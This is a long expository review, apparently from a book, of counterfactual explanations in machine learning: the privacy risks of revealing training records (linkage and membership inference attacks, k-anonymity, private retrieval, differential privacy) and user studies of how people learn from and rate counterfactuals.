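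The limit of two differences does not apply to time series, images and text, and researchers have not agreed on a replacement. If a method copies twenty time steps in three channels, a reader may see one change where a program counts sixty. In a photograph that a network divides into a 7 × 7 grid, swapping one cell covers the same area as swapping four cells in a 14 × 14 grid. Counts of changes are therefore comparable only between methods that use the same unit.

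Actionability also often matters less. A patient cannot choose to change a fifth of a second of a heartbeat, and nobody can change a kingfisher's beak. Such counterfactuals are mainly useful for checking which patterns affect a model's output, or for teaching people to recognise those patterns.

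## The privacy cost of showing real records

A native counterfactual is somebody's record. If a lender explains a refusal by pointing to the most similar approved customer, the applicant learns something about that customer's finances. Even so, researchers have often presented counterfactuals as safe for privacy. Brughmans and colleagues write that counterfactuals let organisations explain decisions "without disclosing any trade secrets or private data", although the simplest version of NICE returns a training record unchanged. David Martens, one of those colleagues, later described the problem with Goethals and Sörensen in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (2022), where they call it the explanation linkage attack.

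### The explanation linkage attack

Removing names from a dataset does not make it anonymous if the records contain other public attributes whose combination is rare. Privacy researchers call these attributes quasi-identifiers. Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, cites an estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth can together identify 87% of people in the US. An attacker who matches a combination to one person can read that person's private attributes, such as income, from the rest of the record.

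In Goethals's example, the quasi-identifiers are age, gender and city. Lisa has applied for credit, and the other three women are in the lender's training data:

| Person | Age | Gender | City | Salary | Status | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 21 | Female | Brussels | $50,000 | Single | Refuse |
| Fiona | 24 | Female | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Approve |
| Gina | 27 | Female | Antwerp | $80,000 | Married | Approve |
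| Ingrid | 26 | Female | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Refuse |

Lisa's nearest unlike neighbour is Fiona, so the lender tells Lisa that she would have got the loan if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Lisa applies these changes to her own details and gets a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. The seven other people in the data are men or live in Brussels, so Lisa can tell that this is Fiona if she knows the ages and cities of the lender's customers. Listing only the differences doesn't hide the features that match. Lisa also learns that Fiona is single, because the explanation doesn't mention a change in relationship status.

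Lisa came across Fiona's record by chance, but someone who wanted to know Fiona's salary could look for it by submitting an application with Fiona's age, gender and city and a low salary. Fiona would then probably be the nearest approved customer.

The attack assumes the attacker knows who is in the dataset. Otherwise Lisa could not rule out another 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who had never been a customer. Under this assumption, Goethals measured the risk in six datasets by counting the people with a unique combination of quasi-identifiers. Their share ranged from 3.2% in census data to 83.7% in German credit data. Much of this variation comes from the choice of quasi-identifiers. The German data had eight, including job, housing and time at the current address, and few outsiders would know all of them. The figures also cover everyone in the dataset, whereas retrieval exposes only the people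 whose records it returns.

### Hiding one person among several

Goethals and colleagues propose k-anonymous counterfactuals, which replace exact quasi-identifiers with ranges or lists that fit at least k people in the data. In the example, the method combines Fiona's record with that of Gina, a similar approved customer, and widens the age to 24–27. Ingrid also fits this description, so the explanation is 3-anonymous. Lisa now reads that she would need to be three to six years older, live in Antwerp and earn $60,000.

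This advice is less reliable because the model refused Ingrid, who is 26 and has the same salary and status as Fiona. Goethals and colleagues measure this problem with pureness. An explanation covers a set of value combinations, and pureness is the share of them that the model puts in the wanted class. If the explanation covers ages 24 to 27, and the model approves a woman with this salary and status at 24 and 25 but refuses her at 26 and 27, pureness is 50%.

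They also measure information loss, the share of each quasi-identifier's range that the explanation covers, averaged over the quasi-identifiers. The ages in the data run from 23 to 70, so a range of three years covers 3/47, or 6.4%. Gender and city are still exact, so the average loss across the three is 2.1%.

Their algorithm, CF-K, anonymises only the records that the lender uses as explanations. Goethals compared it with Mondrian, a standard algorithm that anonymises a whole dataset, using k = 10:

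| Dataset | Information loss, CF-K | Information loss, Mondrian | Pureness, CF-K | Pureness, Mondrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.6% | 16.0% | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Contraception | 3.8% | 7.1% | 93.2% | 69.2% |
| German credit | 21.4% | 59.6% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Heart disease | 2.8% | 53.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital costs | 3.4% | 26.0% | 91.4% | 63.8% |
| Informs income | 10.0% | 36.3% | 85.3% | 72.4% |

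CF-K lost less information on every dataset, and its pureness was at least as high. The loss was greatest on the German data, where the most people were unique. In five of the six datasets, more information was lost for the smaller demographic group, because fewer people share its members' attributes. Explanations that use the records of minority members would therefore tend to be vaguer.

The anonymised records remained fairly plausible. On the German data, their average distance to the five nearest training records was 2.80, compared with 2.64 for unchanged neighbours and 3.54 for the plausibility version of NICE.

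*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports that making sets of counterfactuals 2-anonymous usually protected sensitive attributes better but greatly reduced validity. Many attacks that matched the results against outside data still succeeded. The test did not use CF-K, whose code was not public. CF-K favours groups with high pureness, which may explain why it kept more explanations valid.

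Even a successful k-anonymous explanation hides only whose record was used and still shows the exact private attributes. Lisa cannot tell which of the three women the lender used, but two of them earn $60,000 and are single. If all three earned $60,000, she would learn Fiona's salary without knowing whose record it was. Someone who knows that Gina is married can rule her out, and an attacker may be able to narrow the group further by combining several explanations.

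### Recombined records

Methods that copy only some values from a record usually expose less. If Fiona's salary of $60,000 is enough to get Lisa approved, NICE can copy that value alone. The result, a 21-year-old in Brussels who earns $60,000, matches nobody in the data. But if the model also requires Fiona's age and city, NICE copies those too and returns her complete record. An attacker can also obtain her record by submitting her age, gender, city and status with a lower salary, because NICE then has to copy only the salary to complete it.

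Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, counted how many training records were identical to each counterfactual. They compared NICE's mixtures with the KD-tree version of DiCE, which retrieves training records:

| Dataset | Features | Identical records, NICE | Identical records, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 23 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
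| Census income (ACS) | 10 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| Adult income | 9 | 0.76 | 1.22 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 8 | 3.02 | 3.45 |

An average above 1 means that some people have identical records. An average of 0.81 suggests that the retrieval program altered some records, since an unchanged record would always match itself. Recombination removed almost all exact matches on the dataset with 23 features but few on the dataset with eight, where a mixed record is more likely to match a real person's. However, a record that several people share does not identify any one of them, and the averages do not show how many counterfactuals matched exactly one person.

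Even a counterfactual that doesn't copy a record can reveal whether someone was in the training data. This is sensitive if, for example, everyone in the data has the same disease. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) introduced a membership inference attack that compares the distance between a person and their counterfactual with the distances produced by models trained without that person.

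Researchers often score these attacks by the chance that they rank a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, cites a score of 0.679 for one generative method on the home-equity data, but it also cites scores close to 0.5 in several other settings.

Babaei and colleagues designed an attack that needs only a collection of released counterfactuals and a small sample from the same population, with no access to the model. It scored 0.49–0.53 on the three larger datasets and 0.60–0.69 on the reoffending data. They conclude that more realistic counterfactuals are more vulnerable. But the attack scored highest, at 0.69, against a version of Wachter and colleagues' method, whose counterfactuals never matched a training record. Avoiding exact copies therefore keeps training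 records from being shown directly but does not necessarily prevent this attack.

### Private counterfactual retrieval

Applicants have data to protect too. Someone who can apply only a few times might want to know what would get her approved before showing the lender her finances. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) proposes a way to do this, and *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) develops several versions. The applicant receives the approved record closest to her own, but the lender learns neither her data nor which record she received.

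The lender stores the approved records on two servers that must not share what they receive. The basic version works as follows:

1. The applicant adds random numbers to her feature values and sends a differently scrambled version to each server.
2. For each stored record, each server calculates the squared distance to the scrambled values, adds a random mask and returns the result.
3. The applicant combines the two answers for each record, which cancels the random parts and leaves the true squared distance.
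4. She fetches the closest record with a protocol that hides her choice from the servers and gives her no other record.

Suppose there is one feature, with a value of 4 for the applicant and 7 for a stored record, so the squared distance is 9. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 101. The applicant picks the random number 10 and sends 4 + 10 = 14 to the first server and 4 + 2 × 10 = 24 to the second. The servers share the random number 20. The first returns (7 − 14)² + 20 = 69. The second calculates (7 − 24)² + 2 × 20 = 329 and returns the remainder, 26.

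The applicant subtracts 10² from the first answer and 4 × 10² from the second, which leaves remainders of 70 and 30. Doubling the first remainder and subtracting the second gives 110, whose remainder is 9, the correct squared distance.

Neither server can work out the applicant's value alone, because any value could have produced the number it received. Her privacy depends on the servers never combining their numbers, because together they could subtract 14 from 24 to find the random number, 10, and then subtract that from 14 to recover her value of 4.

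In the basic version, the applicant learns her distance to every approved record and the full details of the nearest one. Meel and colleagues reduce this leakage with two other versions, one that reveals only the differences between distances and one that adds noise too small to change their order. In a test with five artificial records, reported leakage fell by about a third with the first and by more than 70% with the second. However, the leakage reported for the basic version is more than the total information that five such records could contain, so the size of these reductions is uncertain.

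On the reoffending data, leakage hardly changed, falling from 1.51437 to 1.51436 and 1.51427. Meel and colleagues sampled 100,000 possible databases of five records each. In their units, identifying one of them, if all are equally likely, takes a leakage of about 1.5144. An applicant with the list of possible databases could therefore nearly always tell which one the lender had, whichever version it used. The noise probably helped so little because it could only be 0 or 1.

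The method finds the exact nearest record if all features are whole numbers. Other values need rounding, which can make the wrong record seem closest. In a test with 500 records from a wine dataset, accuracy improved with finer rounding and fell as the noise increased.

An applicant can also keep some features fixed without telling the lender which ones, though this takes three servers. The more private version first finds the records that match on those features, then reveals distances only for them.

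None of this protects Fiona, because Lisa still receives her record. An attacker could even retrieve it directly by fixing age, gender and city to match Fiona's, and the lender could not notice because it cannot see the query.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism*, apply it to counterfactuals. For any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible counterfactuals, they require:

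Pr[counterfactual from D₁ is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[counterfactual from D₂ is in O]

The same limit must hold for a whole series of queries. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.025, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 2.5%, while with ε = 0.75 it can slightly more than double that probability. Ordinary retrieval cannot meet this requirement for any ε, because Lisa always receives Fiona's record if it is in the data and never receives it otherwise.

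To avoid showing a real record, Yang and colleagues generate a new input. They train an autoencoder on the records, adding noise to its training objective, and average the compressed records in each class to get a noisy typical example, or prototype. They start from the prototype of the wanted class and search for an input that is close to the query and that the model assigns to that class. The search does not use the training records again, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

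On census income data, 91.8% of these counterfactuals changed the model's output at ε = 0.025 and 96.8% at ε = 0.75, compared with 97.2% for DiCE. At ε = 0.025, which gives stronger protection, they were generally further from the query than DiCE's. The autoencoder also rebuilt records less accurately as ε fell.

*Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) describes a simpler method for logistic regression. It adds noise to the applicant's predicted probability of approval, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and uses it to calculate how far the applicant must move to reach the target score. With ε = 1, the average size of the noise is 1, as large as the whole range of probabilities. An applicant with a probability of 0.3 would then have about a 62% chance of getting a noisy value of exactly 0 or 1, which is of little use for working out how much she needs to change.

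Both methods treat the model as fixed, although the lender trained it on the same records without adding noise. The model's predictions can therefore still reveal information about those records. A lender could train the model itself with differential privacy. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that this reduces membership leakage and doesn't necessarily make explanations worse, but that releasing counterfactuals can substantially weaken the protection.

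The four approaches protect different people and have different costs:

| Approach | Whom it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| k-anonymous counterfactuals | The customer whose record the lender uses | Exact advice and some validity |
| Recombination | The same customer, but with no guarantee | Evidence that the values have occurred together |
| Private retrieval | The applicant | The lender's ability to notice suspicious queries |
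| Differentially private generation | Everyone in the training data, to a degree set by ε | The real case, some closeness and often some validity |

Private retrieval could be combined with one of the other approaches, for example by storing differentially private synthetic records on the servers instead of real customers' records. That would protect both the applicant and the customers, but the applicant would no longer have evidence that someone like her had been approved.

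## Experiments on what people learn from counterfactuals

Benchmarks measure how close or plausible a counterfactual is, but not whether anyone learns from it. In a 2021 review of 100 counterfactual methods, Keane and colleagues found that few researchers had checked. Of the 117 papers they covered, 36 included a user study, and 25 (21%) tested a specific method on people. User studies had compared only seven of the 100 methods with another method. Many of the other studies compared giving people counterfactuals with giving them no explanation, which can show that counterfactuals help but not what makes one better than another. They also criticised many of the studies for small samples and poor statistics, and noted that the share of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew.

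Later counts cover explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject and confirmed that 128 of them, or 0.7%, had tested explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because they looked for tests only in papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their list left out the common phrase "user study". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as the 128, but found that most of these studies lacked a baseline for comparison or a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but tells the reader nothing useful.

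Neither figure updates the 21% for counterfactual methods. The clearer change since 2021 is that researchers have run controlled experiments on some of the criteria, including closeness, plausibility and the kind of feature that changes.

### The basic design

These experiments measure what people can do after seeing explanations, not what they think of them. A typical one has four steps:

1. Assign people to groups at random. One group gets counterfactuals, and the others get a different kind of explanation or none.
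2. Show everyone a series of inputs and the model's outputs, adding each group's explanations.
3. Take the explanations away and ask people to predict the model's output for new inputs, or to complete a task that depends on understanding it.
4. Compare the groups' scores.

The control group is needed because people can learn from the outputs alone. Someone who sees DeepDrink's verdicts on 40 drinkers can notice that people who drank more are more often over the limit. Suppose people who saw counterfactuals then predict 64% of verdicts correctly, and a control group that saw only the verdicts predicts 59%. Guessing would give 50%, so the first group did 14 points better than chance, but only five of those points come from the explanations.

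### Counterfactual and causal explanations

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used this design with SafeLimit, an app much like DeepDrink. SafeLimit used a standard formula to calculate whether someone was over the limit, based on their weight, gender, drinking time, units of alcohol and whether they had eaten.

They recruited 127 people online. In the training phase, each person judged 40 drinkers and learned the app's verdict after each answer. For a woman who was over the limit after four units, the counterfactual group read that she would have been under it with three. The causal group read that she was over the limit because she drank four units. The control group read only that she was over the limit. In the test phase, everyone judged another 40 drinkers without feedback or explanations. At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with the explanations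 and their trust in the app, each on a scale from 8 to 40.

| Group | People | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The percentages combine both phases. Even in training, people answered before they saw the explanation for that drinker, so a higher score had to come from earlier explanations. Out of 80 drinkers, the counterfactual group got about 51 right and the control group about 47. This difference was statistically significant, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The experiment therefore supports giving counterfactuals over giving no explanation, but it does not show that people learn more from them than from causal explanations.

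People liked and trusted counterfactuals significantly more than causal explanations, but counterfactuals did not help them predict what the app would do significantly better. Compared with the control group, people given counterfactuals predicted the app better but were not significantly more satisfied. Satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to learning in both comparisons. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation people like, but learn little from, could lead them to trust a system more than they should.

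### Categories and numbers

Warren and colleagues also compared how well people did on different features. Each drinker in the experiment illustrated one feature, and each question in the test phase specified which one to consider. People did better on the two categorical features, gender and whether the drinker had eaten, than on the numerical ones, weight and drinking time. They also improved on the categorical features between training and testing, but not on the numerical ones. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations do not seem to have caused it.

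The number of values a feature can take may matter more than whether it is numeric or categorical. The drinkers had 60 drinking times and 36 weights, but only four amounts of alcohol and two values for each categorical feature. In the test phase, people did better on units of alcohol than on weight or drinking time, even though all three are numeric.

People may also have done better on categories partly because those questions were easier. To illustrate gender, Warren and colleagues picked drinkers whose verdict would change if their gender did. Women reach a higher blood alcohol level than men of the same weight after the same drinks, so every woman in this set had to be over the limit and every man under it. Gender alone would then be enough to answer these questions correctly. Whether someone had eaten works in the same way, but no single weight or drinking time predicts the verdict like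 this.

*User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis, combines this experiment with two more, of 136 and 211 participants. It concludes that counterfactuals improve understanding, slightly more than causal explanations do, and that people understand explanations about categories more easily. These results motivated the case-based method that turns numerical differences into words such as "high" or "higher". But the SafeLimit experiment compared features that were already categories with features that were numbers, so it did not test whether people learn more about weight when "100 kg" becomes "high".

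### Closest or plausible: the Alien Zoo

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested a choice that every counterfactual method involves, between returning the smallest change that works and staying within the data. They used a game called the Alien Zoo, in which the player looks after a pack of aliens and decides how many leaves of each of five plants to feed them. The pack grows on a good diet and shrinks on a bad one. The player starts with ten aliens and doesn't know what they eat.

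Under the hidden rule, the second plant made the pack grow only if the player also fed the pack one or two leaves of the fourth plant or at least four of the fifth. The first and third plants had no effect. A decision tree trained on data generated from this rule calculated the growth.

The game lasted 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw their last two choices beside counterfactuals, which were diets that would have given a better result. One group received the closest counterfactuals, which changed the player's diet as little as possible. The other group received only counterfactuals from the training data, which Kuhl and colleagues called plausible. They expected the plausible ones to work better because typical examples should help people build an accurate picture of the data.

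They recruited 100 people through a crowdsourcing site, 50 for each group, and excluded 26 who failed quality checks set in advance. This left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

Players who saw the closest counterfactuals built larger packs, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The gap widened during the game and was significant in the last two rounds, but not when averaged over all 12.

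Pack size exaggerates differences in skill because each round multiplies the result of the one before. A player who multiplies the pack by 1.2 every round ends with about 89 aliens, while a player who multiplies it by 1.3 ends with about 233. A gap in pack size late in the game can therefore come from slightly better choices throughout, and does not show that one group suddenly understood the rule.

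Other measures showed no significant difference. Both groups made their decisions faster as the game went on, and to a similar degree. Afterwards, players said which plants mattered and rated the feedback:

| Measure | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on which plants were relevant, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Correct answers on which plants were irrelevant, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
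| The feedback helped increase the pack, 1–5 | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| The player could make use of the feedback, 1–5 | 3.78 | 3.61 |
| The feedback would help others, 1–5 | 3.75 | 3.65 |

Guessing would give 2.5 correct answers on each of the first two questions. The closest group was not significantly better than chance at naming the relevant plants, although it had fed its aliens better. Its players may have learned which diets worked without being able to say which plants made them work.

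### Why the closest counterfactuals helped

A counterfactual that makes a small change makes it easier to see what mattered. Suppose a player feeds the pack only five leaves of the second plant, and the pack shrinks. The closest counterfactual might add one leaf of the fourth plant. The nearest successful diet in the training data might add two leaves of the fourth plant, three of the first and one of the third. Both diets work, but with the second, the player has to guess which of the three added plants made the difference.

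Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the larger differences may have taken players more mental effort to process. They also suggest that a small change may feel more plausible, since it describes a world almost like the real one, and that narrowly missing a better result may motivate players to improve. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

It also could not show the main benefit of plausible counterfactuals. Kuhl and colleagues point out that every diet seems equally likely to a new player, who doesn't know what aliens normally eat. A loan applicant, by contrast, would notice that advice to wait until the age of 140 is absurd.

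The data add to the problem because the diets missing from the training sample were just as possible as those in it. Kuhl and colleagues generated every possible diet and trained the model on only a sample, so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Players in the plausible group therefore got larger changes that were no more realistic. In a lender's data, by contrast, some combinations of features may be missing because no customer could have them.

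The experiment is therefore good evidence that people learn less from more distant counterfactuals, but it does not show that plausibility is worthless where people know the subject or where unrealistic advice could fail. The game also left out most obstacles to acting on advice, since players could change any plant without affecting the others. Kuhl and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small and call for larger follow-up studies.

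### Retrieved cases against synthetic ones

The plausible group in the Alien Zoo comes closest to testing native counterfactuals, since its players saw only diets from the training data. But a formula generated these diets, so they were not records of real events. A brief literature search found no experiment comparing what one group learned from retrieved real cases with what another learned from synthetic counterfactuals.

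Two other experiments came close to comparing synthetic counterfactuals with ones that use real data, but neither did. Warren and colleagues made all of SafeLimit's counterfactuals synthetically, by changing one feature until the verdict flipped. Vandenhende and colleagues compared two methods in their bird-identification test, but both used regions of real photographs.

A retrieved case is real, but it is also likely to be further from the query and to differ in more features, so a direct test would have to separate these effects. One experiment could give everyone the same feature values and tell half of them that the values belong to a real customer. Any difference between the two groups would come from knowing that the case was real. Another experiment could measure the effect of the extra differences by comparing the nearest unlike neighbour with a counterfactual that NICE builds from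 it.

When people make their own counterfactuals, they do not always seem to look for the smallest possible change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an experiment in which 42 people made counterfactuals for 50 images of handwritten digits that a model had misclassified. They made much larger edits than the automated methods did, and tended to produce complete, recognisable examples of the other digit, which are closer to typical real cases than to minimal changes. But people already know what digits look like, unlike alien diets, and the explanations they produce are not necessarily the ones they would learn most from.

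### House prices and ranges of values

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested counterfactuals on a more familiar subject. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model that used ten features, such as living area and year of construction. One of the four groups got no explanation, and another got scores for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The third got an ordinary counterfactual, a single set of feature values that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The fourth got an interval counterfactual, which gave a range for each feature. An ordinary counterfactual might give a living area of 95 m², and an interval one 90–100 m².

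The experiment measured performance in three ways:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate the true price after seeing the model's prediction and the explanation | Only the interval group did significantly better than the control group |
| Estimate the true price and the model's prediction from the features alone | No significant differences |
| Choose whether to rely on the model or on oneself | The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group, but only when it could see all the features |

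Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, but on the first task the types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The estimated reduction in error was about 0.16 for intervals and 0.12 for ordinary counterfactuals on the study's standardised scale. Compared with the control group, the reduction was significant for intervals and narrowly missed significance for ordinary counterfactuals. The study is weak evidence for intervals over single points, and it does not show that single points are useless.

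The second task is the closest to the test with SafeLimit, and no explanation helped with it. People could use an explanation while it was in front of them, but they did not become better at predicting the model without it. Even the improvement on the first task might not reflect understanding. The model's prediction was on the screen, so a person could do better by staying closer to it, and the interval group was also the one that later relied on the model more.

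Relying on the model was often sensible in this experiment, because people tended to make larger errors when they trusted their own judgment. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy. A better test of appropriate trust would include some poor predictions and measure whether explanations help people reject them.

### Confidence without accuracy

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would answer altered versions of a question, first without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The test was counterfactual because people had to predict what the model would do if the input were different, although the explanations themselves were not counterfactuals.

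With explanations, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers over 700 questions. If the researchers had only asked people to rate how well they could predict the model, the explanations would have looked very successful.

### What a score can and cannot measure

A performance score reveals this kind of false confidence, but what it measures depends on which answers count as correct. In the SafeLimit experiment, the correct answer was the app's verdict. If the app had wrongly ignored whether people had eaten, the best students would have learned to ignore it too. They would have scored well and understood the model, but known less about alcohol. Scoring people against the true outcome has the opposite problem, because someone who already knows a lot about house prices can do well without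 understanding the model.

People can also get the same score using different kinds of knowledge. A person might understand how weight and drinking time combine, remember a few similar drinkers, or use a rule of thumb that happens to fit the test. Researchers can tell these apart by adding questions where the strategies lead to different answers. They can also ask people which features matter, as Kuhl and colleagues did with the plants.

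Prediction is also not the main purpose of many counterfactuals. An applicant who reads that a loan $2,000 smaller would have been approved may find this useful because she knows exactly what to do next, even if she gets no better at predicting the lender's decisions about other people. A good score on a prediction test would not show that she could manage with a smaller loan, or that the lender would approve her if she reapplied. None of these experiments followed people who had received a real decision about themselves and tried to change it.

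## Experiments in which people rate or choose counterfactuals

Researchers can also ask people to rate counterfactuals on a scale, or to choose which of two suggestions they would rather follow. Neither task shows whether someone has learned how a model works, but a participant can rate a dozen explanations in 15 minutes, so researchers can compare many counterfactuals. They can also ask whether people would act on the advice, which a prediction test does not cover.

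### Early comparisons

In 2019, Dodge, Liao and colleagues compared four ways to explain a model's predictions about which defendants would reoffend. Dodge (2022) recounts the results in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*. The case-based explanations gave the share of people with identical records who had reoffended, such as six out of ten. The counterfactual explanations identified a single change, such as a different age, that would have changed the prediction. Of the other two styles, one gave reoffending rates for whole groups and the other listed how strongly each feature affected the prediction.

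Participants judged the case-based style the least fair. One objected that the system had compared the defendant with only 22 others, of whom little more than half had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people identical to the defendant had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. Keane and colleagues report that counterfactuals had the most impact of the four styles.

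The counterfactuals in that study changed only one feature. Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*, asked 164 people to evaluate explanations from several methods and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance mattered most. Keane and colleagues report that the same researchers varied the number of changes over a series of studies, and that people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one. This is compatible with Keane and Smyth's upper limit of two, but not with the assumption that fewer changes are always better.

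### Dodge's argument against cases

Dodge concludes that designers should avoid case-based explanations unless the model itself works by comparing neighbours. The argument has four parts:

- **People dislike them.** Besides the 2019 study, Dodge cites work by Binns and colleagues in which decisions seemed less just when a similar case explained them, mainly when the same people compared several styles. Dodge also cites van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, who found that explanations by example did not improve people's performance but seemed to persuade them to follow advice even when it was wrong.
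- **They rely on distance.** Far from the decision boundary, moving a short distance never changes the outcome, while near the boundary it may. Two people who look alike in the data may also differ in something that nobody recorded.
- **They are weak evidence.** A similar case describes the data around the query but does not justify the decision, and the neighbours may even contradict it.
- **They need the training data.** The organisation must still have the data and be allowed to show it.

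The best reply is that Dodge is criticising factual cases, which show what happened to similar people. Dodge objects that these hardly use the decision boundary, and prefers explanations that relate the query to it, such as single-feature counterfactuals. A nearest unlike neighbour also does this if the model itself puts the neighbour in the other class, because the boundary must then lie somewhere between the neighbour and the query. A counterfactual built from an explanation case crosses the boundary by changing only one or two features. Unlike some of the 2019 explanations, it cannot contradict the model, because the method has already checked the model's output.

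Some objections remain despite this reply. A distant neighbour gives little information about where the boundary lies, the record people see still depends on a distance measure, and the objection about access to data still stands. The reply also covers only what an unlike neighbour can show and does not address whether people want to see one.

### Ratings of unlike neighbours

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, tested this on 89 people, most of whom had a background in science or technology. Each participant entered the details of 12 visits to a pub, and a case-based system predicted whether the drinker was over the legal limit. The system explained its prediction by showing the most similar case in one of four ways: alone, with a table of the similarities, with a short text about the similarities, or with the nearest unlike neighbour.

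Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it gave good information for assessing the decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions. All four versions received favourable ratings on average, but the one with the unlike neighbour scored lowest. On all three questions, it scored about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than the version with a table. Participants also found it about 0.3 points less convincing than the similar case alone, and trusted the system slightly less.

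A lower rating may have been the right response, because an unlike neighbour shows that someone similar had a different result, which is a reason to doubt the prediction. About half of the 12 predictions were wrong, although nobody told the participants. Gates and colleagues found that ratings depended on whether the prediction was correct, but they did not report whether the unlike neighbour helped people spot the errors. They mention an earlier study by Doyle and others in which unlike neighbours had little effect overall but were useful when people thought a recommendation was incorrect.

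The experiment also used the unlike neighbour to help people judge a prediction rather than to tell them what to change. Someone who wants to know how to get a loan may value an unlike neighbour more than someone deciding whether to believe a breath test.

### Which qualities go with satisfaction

An overall rating does not show why someone likes an explanation, so Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings on eight scales in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. They used CounterEval, a dataset they had collected earlier, in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals. In one scenario, a divorced 31-year-old woman left education after high school, works 20 hours a week and earns less than average. The counterfactual is that she would earn more than average if she had a bachelor's degree. Most of the scenarios came from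 existing counterfactual methods, but the researchers altered some to get a wider range of quality.

The scales measured overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. Feasibility meant that the person could realistically make the change, and trust meant believing that the change would bring about the promised outcome. Complexity ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), and the other scales ran from 1 to 6.

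After excluding ten people who failed quality checks, Domnich and colleagues had 5,880 sets of ratings. They used linear regression to predict satisfaction from the other seven scales, and then repeated the analysis without feasibility and trust:

| Rated quality | Coefficient, all seven | Coefficient, without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 | – |
| Feasibility | 0.36 | – |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.41 |
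| Complexity | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Understandability | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| **Variation in satisfaction explained** | **76%** | **58%** |

Each coefficient is the predicted change in satisfaction when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same. If two people give the same ratings except that one scores feasibility at 2 and the other at 5, the model predicts that their satisfaction will differ by about 1.1 points.

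The coefficients do not show what would happen if a method made its suggestions more feasible. The same person gave all eight ratings for a scenario, so someone who disliked it may have marked it down on most scales. Feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness tended to rise and fall together. This correlation would also explain why consistency and fairness seem much more important when feasibility and trust are left out. Fairness may matter more than its coefficient of 0.02 suggests, since every scenario with a low fairness rating also had low satisfaction.

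The ideal score for complexity is 0, in the middle of the scale, and highly satisfied people mostly gave scores near it. A linear regression cannot represent satisfaction that peaks in the middle, so the small coefficient does not show that complexity hardly matters.

Domnich and colleagues also report that rating patterns differed with people's medical background and their experience of machine learning. They tested six background characteristics, and these two had p-values of 0.016 and 0.030. Neither difference would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so the finding needs to be replicated.

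### Real profiles and a refused car loan

The people in CounterEval judged advice to imaginary strangers. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) made the advice more personal in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*. They recruited 362 working people in Japan who were interested in a car loan, and asked them to imagine applying for one worth a third of their annual income. The participants submitted their own details, including education, job and working hours. Two weeks later, they all learned that an AI system had refused the loan.

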